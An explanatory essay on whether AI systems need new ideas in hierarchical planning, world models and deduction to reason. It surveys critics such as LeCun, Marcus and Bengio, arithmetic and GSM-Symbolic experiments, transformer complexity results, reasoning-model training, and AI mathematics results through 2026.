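# Do machines need new ideas about hierarchical planning, prediction and deduction before they can reason?

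## What is said to be missing, and what counts as reasoning

Reasoning, in artificial intelligence (AI), means getting from what a system already has (facts, observations, a goal) to conclusions or actions that nobody supplied in advance. Computers have done some of this for decades. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives examples in *If We Succeed*: navigation software that searches for routes, logic programs that check chip designs before production, and systems that draw up large plans in logistics and manufacturing. In each case, people first describe the problem in a formal language, and the program works within that description.

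Since about 2012, most of the field has worked on a different kind of system, the neural network. It consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until given inputs produce the wanted outputs. Researchers call this deep learning when the network has many layers. A neural network learns from examples, so it needs no formal description of its problem. Networks have tended to improve as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and computing power, a practice known as scaling.

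Researchers disagree about whether scaling also produces reasoning in systems that learn. Some hold that the field still lacks ideas about how such a system could plan at several levels of detail, predict the results of its actions and deduce reliably. Others hold that scale and further training have supplied these abilities or soon will. Neither side denies that a machine can plan and deduce once someone has given it a formal problem.

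### The terms

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. A cook, for example, works out when to start the rice, the fish and the sauce so that all three are hot at eight. In hierarchical planning, the planner first settles coarse steps or subgoals, then fills in the details of each. A family moving house chooses a date and books a van well before deciding what to pack in each box.

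A world model is the part of a system that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. A shopper uses one when she leaves the bottom tin of a pyramid alone because she predicts that the others would fall. Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If the shop closes on Sundays and today is Sunday, then the shop is closed. Search means generating several possible continuations, comparing them and going back from those that fail. Someone solving a sudoku does this when they pencil in a 4, run into a contradiction two rows later and rub it out.

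A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model with further training that makes it write long chains of thought. Most of this training is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose answers a program can check. A chat assistant that writes several paragraphs of arithmetic before telling five friends how to split a restaurant bill is probably using a reasoning model.

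### Why levels matter

Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions at every moment and needs 12 actions in a row to reach its goal. There are 10^12 possible sequences, and a computer that checked a million a second would take more than eleven days to check them all. If someone gives the robot three places to pass on the way, spaced to divide the route into four stretches of three actions, each stretch has only 10^3 possible sequences. The robot can solve the stretches one after another, so it has to check at most 4 × 10^3 sequences, which takes the same computer four thousandths of a second.

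A plan of d steps with b choices at each step has b^d possible sequences. If the plan is divided into k equal stretches with known endpoints, there are only k × b^(d/k) sequences to search. With ten choices at each step, a 24-step plan has 10^24 possible sequences, while eight stretches of three steps have 8,000 in total.

All of this assumes that someone has told the robot where to pass. Suppose instead that it must choose the three places itself from a list of 1,000 candidates. If it tries every combination and works out each stretch afresh, it faces 10^9 combinations of 4,000 sequences each, which is four times the work of the flat search. Storing the stretches it has already solved reduces the total to about a million sequences. But this method needs the list of candidates, and outside a puzzle nobody has such a list. A kitchen or a research project has too many possible intermediate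 states to list, and most of them are useless as subgoals. Subgoals also interfere with one another. A traveller who takes "buy the cheapest train ticket" as a subgoal may achieve it and then find that the train arrives after the last ferry. The calculation therefore shows how much work good subgoals can save, but not how to find them.

Everyday tasks take far more than 12 steps. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell contrasts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players and can look 60 or more moves ahead, with driving to work, which takes tens of millions of motor control decisions. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he told Brodsky that a vacation takes 800 million muscle activations and that researchers have known since the 1960s that planning only at that level is intractable.

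Prediction is a separate reason to use levels. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gave the example of a cook making crêpes in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). An observer can predict many minutes ahead that the cook will mix, ladle, fry and flip, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead. To predict far ahead, a system therefore has to leave out the right details.

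Classical AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, mostly relied on people to supply the levels of a plan. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) ranked a plan's conditions by importance, so that a robot could first plan a route through a building as if every door were open, then add the steps for opening doors. In hierarchical task networks, programmers write a library of recipes that break a task such as "travel to the conference" into smaller and smaller tasks. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh brought a similar device, called options, into reinforcement learning in 1999. An option is a packaged behaviour, such as "walk to the door", with a condition for starting, a rule for choosing actions and a condition for stopping. A learner can select it as if it were a single action. All three methods work, but a human designer usually supplied the useful levels, recipes or options.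 Researchers have since tried to get systems to discover options for themselves, with less settled results.

### The lists of missing ingredients

Several well-known researchers have published lists of what learning systems lack. They overlap less than one might expect.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, start from child development. Infants know early that objects persist and are solid, and that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues want machines to have this intuitive physics and psychology, along with compositionality (building new ideas by recombining old ones) and learning-to-learn (using earlier tasks to speed up later ones). The list rests on a distinction between recognising patterns and building causal models that explain what one sees. People who cite the paper tend to forget that its claim is limited to machines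 that think as people do. Lake and colleagues grant that it has little bearing on engineers who don't care whether their system resembles a person.

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, lists ten challenges for deep learning and concludes that other techniques must supplement it. Two of the ten concern planning and deduction. He argues that networks have no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, because they learn correlations between features that have no hierarchy among them, and he expects this to hurt planning as well as grammar. He also says they struggle with open-ended inference, which means drawing conclusions that a text does not spell out. For example, someone who cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" will draw the wrong conclusion about who is going. The remaining challenges, most of which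 *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reproduces, include the difficulty of adding prior knowledge and of telling causation from correlation. Marcus was writing before large language models became the centre of the field, and much of his evidence on language came from recurrent networks, an older design.

Russell published his own account in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a getAbstract interview about the book, he names four breakthroughs still to come: real understanding of language, a system's control over its own computations, cumulative learning of concepts, and reasoning and planning over long time scales. He calls the last the most important because of the subgoal arithmetic. People move between dozens of levels of abstraction, but he says machines mostly cannot create them.

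Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks machines lack what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2", which is slow, deliberate thought, as opposed to the fast, intuitive "System 1". In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) describe larger datasets and more computing power as important but insufficient. They want to add inductive biases, the preferences that lead a learning system to choose one solution over another when both fit the data. They propose, for instance, that a network should assume that a few high-level variables cause what it observes, that each depends directly on only a few others, and that long chains of cause and effect break into short ones. They contrast E = mc², which still holds when the world changes, with an equation that adds five percent to last year's output, which holds only until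 economic conditions change.

LeCun proposed a whole architecture in a 2022 position paper. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on that architecture, lists three challenges: learning world models, learning to reason in a way compatible with deep learning, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions through a hierarchy. A slide by LeCun (2024) lists almost the same items under the question "What are we missing?" and adds memory and common sense.

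The lists overlap most on prediction. Nearly all of them include causal models or world models in some form, although Russell does not consider the idea new and told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s. Hierarchy is central for Russell and LeCun, while Marcus is concerned mainly with hierarchy in sentence structure. The lists differ most on deduction. Dawid and LeCun want reasoning to work by minimising a numerical cost, and they observe that logic fits badly with deep learning because it is not differentiable, meaning that it lacks the smooth response to small changes that network training relies on. Russell, by contrast, expected in 2022 that AI would move back over the coming decade towards modular systems built on logic and probability.

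### The case for general methods

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-inventor of the options just described, thinks such lists repeat an old mistake. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a domain into their systems because it helps in the short term, but that in the long run only methods that use growing computing power matter. His first example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

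Sutton also argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to build in space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things. He thus directly rejects intuitive physics and psychology as built-in parts. His argument is a weaker objection to LeCun, who designs only the machinery for learning and wants the system to learn its own world model, mostly by watching.

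People often cite the essay in defence of ever larger language models. The general methods Sutton has in mind, as Nielsen notes in his commentary, are search and learning, and LeCun's complaint about language models is that they do not search. Someone can therefore accept all of Sutton's history and still think that a bare next-token predictor lacks one of the two methods he recommends.

Later defences are conditional. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that methods built on human ideas of how to attack a problem often plateau quickly, but he limits the lesson to situations close enough to search and learning, and to cases with enough computing power, of which he expects more within five years. Belief in scaling is more common in practice than in print. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says many people in AI think the field already has the right paradigm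 and only needs to scale it up. He disagrees and expects a few conceptual breakthroughs to be necessary.

Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as training data in disguise, because a good assumption can replace a great many examples, perhaps exponentially many. Its advantage may shrink when the dataset is very large. Marcus similarly concedes that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. So the two camps disagree partly about how much data the missing structure would replace. If it would replace a hundred times more data, scaling will probably make up for its absence. Scaling won't make up for a factor of 10^12, and the critics' examples of new situations would then matter most, because training data are scarcest there.

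### How strong is the claim?

"Machines cannot reason" can mean at least three things, and the same author sometimes moves between them.

The incapacity claim holds that the present design cannot reason. Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that current systems "cannot reason or plan", and one reason they gave is that most of them perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. A search that grows with the difficulty of the problem won't fit into a fixed number of steps. This argument is good for a model that has to answer at once, but much weaker for one that writes a chain of thought, because each token it writes is fed back in as input and adds another round of computation.

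The unreliability claim is more modest: the system can do it, but with too many errors or at too high a cost. LeCun takes this line too. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he calls chain of thought a very inefficient way of making a next-token predictor approach reasoning. In the same conversation he says that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, which is an incapacity claim, and then grants that they work well in coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning. That last concession is a large one, because it takes the most familiar kinds of deduction off the list of things such models can't do. (LeCun has a stake in the answer: he founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the alternative.)

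According to the process claim, the system gives right answers but doesn't reach them by reasoning. Dawid and LeCun describe an "illusion of reasoning", and Marcus uses "overattribution", a term from animal psychology, for crediting a system with concepts it doesn't have.

Each claim needs different evidence. A clear success on a new problem of the relevant kind refutes the claim of incapacity. The claim of unreliability depends on error rates and costs, so it can be true of one year's models and false of the next year's. No score by itself can refute the claim about process, and testing that claim requires examining how the system fails or what happens inside it.

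### Judging by results and judging by process

Judging by results means calling a system a reasoner if it solves new problems that require reasoning. Russell describes the field's own standard in these terms, saying that a machine is more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to serve its goals. Judging by process means calling a system a reasoner only if it reaches its answers by the right kind of internal steps.

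The classic case against judging reasoning by results alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of a given length. The machine would talk sensibly just by looking up replies. The problem with the example is the size of the store, which needs an entry for every problem that might come up, and the entries multiply much as the action sequences did for the robot. If testers draw problems from a wide enough range, and the problems differ from the training examples in more than wording, then lookup cannot explain success. The machine must be doing something else, though the score is not enough to tell what.

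Those who judge reasoning by its process disagree about which process is right. Lake and colleagues look for causal models like those of people. LeCun considers search the core of reasoning and thinks it should run over internal representations of the world rather than over words. A logician would ask for valid steps. People often meet none of these standards when they do a familiar sum or drive a familiar road, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a standard that most human thinking fails.

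In practice, the two ways of judging, by process and by results, can lead to similar conclusions when a test changes a problem slightly. Marcus describes a DeepMind system that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a player uses a paddle and ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely shared video said that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. A more advanced successor failed when other researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Language systems of that period were similarly fragile. In an experiment Marcus also reports, Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted one irrelevant sentence into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Someone judging by process would conclude that the systems never had the concepts, and someone judging by results can reach nearly the same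 verdict because the systems failed on new problems.

Such tests can also mislead in the other direction, by making a system seem worse at reasoning than it is. In an obfuscated task, the tester replaces all meaningful names with random strings and keeps the logical structure, so a system that works with the structure should do just as well. But people also find such strings very hard to read, so a lower score may come from difficulty reading them rather than from poor reasoning.

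How a system reaches its answers matters in practice even when it scores well. Its internal method is the best guide to what it will do in cases nobody has tested, which are most of the cases for long plans in the physical world.

### What would count as a new idea

Whether machines "need new ideas" also depends on what counts as a new idea. A change of architecture, the way the parts of a network connect, is the obvious candidate, and LeCun proposes one. Goyal and Bengio point out that inductive biases can also lie in how a network learns. Their table of biases already in use includes self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its input. By this broader standard, the step from a plain language model to a reasoning model was a new idea, although it changed the training and could leave the architecture unchanged.

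The third candidate is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, checks or repeated attempts. In one common harness, a language model writes many answers and a separate program picks the best. LeCun accepts in *Learning Abstractions* that this is a form of search, though a primitive one, and says such a system is no longer a pure language model. He also says the basic idea of combining a generator of candidates with an evaluator goes back to the 1960s. AlphaGo and its successors were new in that they trained the two parts.

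Lists of missing ingredients tend to obscure the possibility that a machine could acquire one without researchers having a new idea. A network might learn to plan in levels because its training rewards it for solving long problems, even if no researcher has worked out how hierarchical planning should go. Lake and colleagues allow for this when they write that future networks could have more structure built in or could learn it from earlier experience. If networks did learn this way, the critics would have been right about what the older systems lacked but wrong about how the field had to supply it.

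With definitions this loose, a sceptic can call almost any advance the arrival of a missing idea, and a believer in scaling can call it engineering. A fairer test of whether scale was enough is to ask whether the earlier recipe, with only more data and computing power, would have produced the ability at an affordable price. If not, something new was needed, and it matters which part of the system contains it. For example, a harness may contain a classical planner, a program that finds plans by searching a formal description of states and actions. If the language model only translates the user's request into that description, the combined system does plan, but it uses a planning idea that is more than fifty years old.

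## Deduction: from school arithmetic to research mathematics

Multiplication is a convenient test of deduction because every digit of the answer follows from the question by fixed rules. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the best-known language models of the time on it. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and GPT-4 got 59%. They also tested the models on two other tasks that take many small steps: a logic puzzle in which clues settle who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

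To test whether the models had had too little practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, which covered most of the possible questions up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new questions of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training examples showed the working as well as the answer. In one run, the researchers kept training long after the scores had stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000, and the model still could not multiply longer numbers.

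They then examined how the models reached their correct answers. They drew each calculation as a graph with one node for each intermediate result, and counted how often pieces of that graph occurred in the training data. The pieces behind correct answers occurred much more often than those behind wrong ones. A model can also get some digits right without learning to multiply. For example, the last digit of 347 × 286 must be 2, because 7 × 6 is 42. In four-digit by two-digit products, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written working with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen, without a general procedure for putting them together. They could not look inside OpenAI's models, so the evidence is only a correlation. Still, a model that was following its own working would not often get the right answer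 from wrong steps.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used easier problems, from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems that may have been in language models' training data. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an added sentence that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the scores of four, in per cent, show the range.

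| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

One problem includes an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a little small. The correct total is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

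Much of the table gives little support to this for the stronger models. GPT-4o lost almost nothing when the numbers changed, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did as well with two extra conditions as with none. The drops among the weaker models are also less certain than they look. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, used a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison with 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change disappeared with each of four other prompt wordings. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of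 the errors may have been arithmetic slips.

None of this addresses the irrelevant sentences, where the drops were largest. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test of their effect on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the test used 945 new distracting sentences written by a language model. Scores fell about as far as they had in 2024. A second model then picked out the 117 sentences that no sensible reader would use in the calculation. With only those, scores fell by at most two percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

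Since GPT-4o was the same version as in the original study, better models cannot fully explain the difference. Many of the distracting sentences were probably ambiguous. A reader may reasonably think that last month's price matters if a school problem mentions it. But the sorting was strict, keeping 12% of the sentences when a different sorter would have kept 36%, and a sentence that nobody would act on is also easy to ignore. The kiwi problem does not seem ambiguous, since small kiwis are still kiwis. The 2024 models made mistakes that a careful child would avoid, though probably fewer than the published figures imply.

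### What a transformer can deduce in one pass

Neither experiment showed whether the failures came from the models' design or their training. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions and then transforms it. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer question gives the network more positions to work on at once but no more layers to work through in sequence. Dawid and LeCun had this limit in mind when they objected that current systems take a constant number of steps.

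A transformer that answers without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length and a gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, finds that essentially all known results for such transformers point to this class.

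Tracking a ball hidden under shuffled cups is a problem that may lie outside TC⁰. Suppose the ball starts under the second of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, and finally 3 and 5. The ball moves from position 2 to 1, stays there, then moves to 4 and to 5, stays again, and ends at 3. The effect of each swap depends on where the previous ones left the ball. For lists of swaps of any length, this problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball through every list without writing down intermediate steps.

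The limit is less severe than it sounds, because a network can combine swaps in parallel. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs, so 1,000 swaps take only about ten rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can express shortcuts of this kind, with the number of layers growing only as the logarithm of the list's length. A model with a hundred layers could therefore handle very long lists in a single pass, if it had learned the method in training.

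Written steps remove the limit altogether. Suppose the model writes the ball's position after every swap: 1, 1, 4, 5, 5, 3. To produce each number it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap in the list, and a few layers are enough to look up these two things and combine them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the general result in much this way. Their theorems relate the number of written steps to what a transformer can do with an input of length n:

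| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

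The second row also depends on unproved beliefs about complexity classes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth cannot evaluate long arithmetic expressions or solve large sets of linear equations without writing out intermediate steps, unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. But a transformer with five layers can evaluate an arithmetic expression of any length if it writes out one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the written solution.

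Transformers can also gain depth without writing out steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on transformers that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In theory, these looped transformers can match written steps, and for some problems they need fewer rounds.

The theorems show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and the experiments conflict. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic and finding the number of edits that turn one word into another. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than those in their training. Dziri and colleagues had also trained GPT-3 on written solutions, but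 it failed on larger problems. They point out that all three of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. GPT-3's failure at multiplication therefore came from its training or from the way it wrote out the working, and does not prove that the architecture lacks something.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. It reported that the full o1 model, with one attempt at each problem, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its method in January 2025 along with its own model, R1.

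The purest version of DeepSeek's method produced a model called R1-Zero. This version starts with an ordinary language model, which gets a mathematics problem and an instruction to think before answering. The model writes a group of solutions, say sixteen, and a program scores each one without grading the reasoning. It gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, plus a small reward for following the required format. For programming problems, the program runs tests instead of comparing answers.

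The next step compares each solution with the rest of its group. If four of the sixteen are right, the average score is 0.25. DeepSeek's method subtracts this average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores, so each right solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right solutions slightly more likely and every token of the wrong ones slightly less likely, with limits on how much the model can change in one update. The model then gets new problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

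DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added some written examples at the start of training, mainly to make the reasoning readable, and further rounds of training later.

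The model can learn only from problems that it already solves sometimes, a weakness that matters for the dispute over this procedure. If all sixteen solutions to a problem are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### A new insight, or more scaling?

Those who see reasoning models as a continuation of scaling can point out that every part of the method is old. Reinforcement learning of this kind dates from the early 1990s, researchers were prompting models to write out their steps by 2022, and the architecture hardly changed. The method also depends on a strong starting model. When DeepSeek applied similar training to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate solutions written by R1.

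OpenAI came close to testing whether scale alone would have given the same ability at an affordable price. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model, without the new kind of training. In OpenAI's own comparison on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Scale had helped, but a cheaper model with the new training did far better. By this measure the field did need something new in the training, though nobody built in the logic, causal models or subgoals that critics had listed.

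Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave a more sceptical account in April 2025. They let models from before and after this training try the same problems many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. A model that finds a solution once in 50 attempts on average has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, and may narrow the range of methods it tries. A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues is consistent with this. They rewarded a small mathematical model from the Qwen family at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct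 rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The first reply is that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of finding it. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and the trained models then stayed ahead however many attempts each model got. The second reply concerns the amount of training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however often it tried.

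Yue's finding probably holds for short training on familiar mathematics, but the replies show that it does not hold in general. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they provide little evidence about the systems that later worked on research problems. A correct answer somewhere in hundreds of attempts is also weak evidence that an ability was "already in the base model", because we would not usually credit a student with being able to prove a theorem if they got the proof right once in 200 tries and could not tell which try was correct.

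### From olympiads to FrontierMath

Competition problems are new each year, so a model cannot have seen the answers. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and one system worked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, earning 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the human contestants' time limit.

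FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

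The two figures come from different sets of problems. The launch set had 50, while Astra was tested on 43, after Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys would have lowered the early scores, but they would not have reduced a score near 97% to 5%. Another reservation is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch keeps some back. A third is that a program checks only the final answer, so a high score is strong evidence that a model's answers are correct but weak evidence that its arguments are sound.

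### Open problems

An open problem has no stored answer to match, so a claim to have solved one needs more checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of the list did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

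The best-checked success came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI first sent the proof to independent mathematicians. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, signed a 19-page companion paper, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. This case is enough to refute the claim that these systems are incapable of deduction. The chain of inferences was long, experts confirmed it, and the conclusion contradicted Erdős's conjecture, so the model could not have copied it from a textbook.

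It does not show how often such attempts fail. In August OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI put the computing cost of each result at less than $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that money on without success.

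On 6 October 2026, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group settles one of those problems, that is about one in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither had independent confirmation when the manuscripts appeared. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse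 the results.

### What a Lean check guarantees

OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs. The author of a Lean proof states the theorem in Lean's formal language and gives a derivation that leaves no step to the reader's judgment. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by the permitted rules. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a random process wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the author has not added axioms or left gaps (which Lean can list), the formal statement is a theorem. An error would then require a fault in the kernel, which is short and has been heavily scrutinized.

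The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that it means the same as the statement in the paper. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove a formal statement whose ordinary counterpart is false. An extra condition or an unusual definition can also turn a hard problem into an easy one. Lean also cannot establish that a problem was open, or that anyone will learn much from the solution. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

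About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a slightly different figure from Retraction Watch, which quoted a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about 50% without full verification. For the rest, readers have to rely on OpenAI's review and whatever outside mathematicians find.

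On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, some of which had problems in the proofs themselves. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but that he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs that were not checked in Lean. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it reflects only the errors people noticed in the first days, and a specialist may need months to check a single hard proof.

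Many of the manuscripts are also difficult to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while another mathematician, Hector Pasten, noted that citations to other authors were better in the papers he looked at. Readers cannot check an argument they cannot follow, so a Lean version is close to the only evidence that the proofs in these manuscripts are valid.

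A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint reports that, according to the company, the model spent 88 hours developing the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. If that is accurate, the language model found the proof before the logic program confirmed it. Russell's forecast of a return to systems built on logic would then apply at most to checking the proof, not to discovering it.

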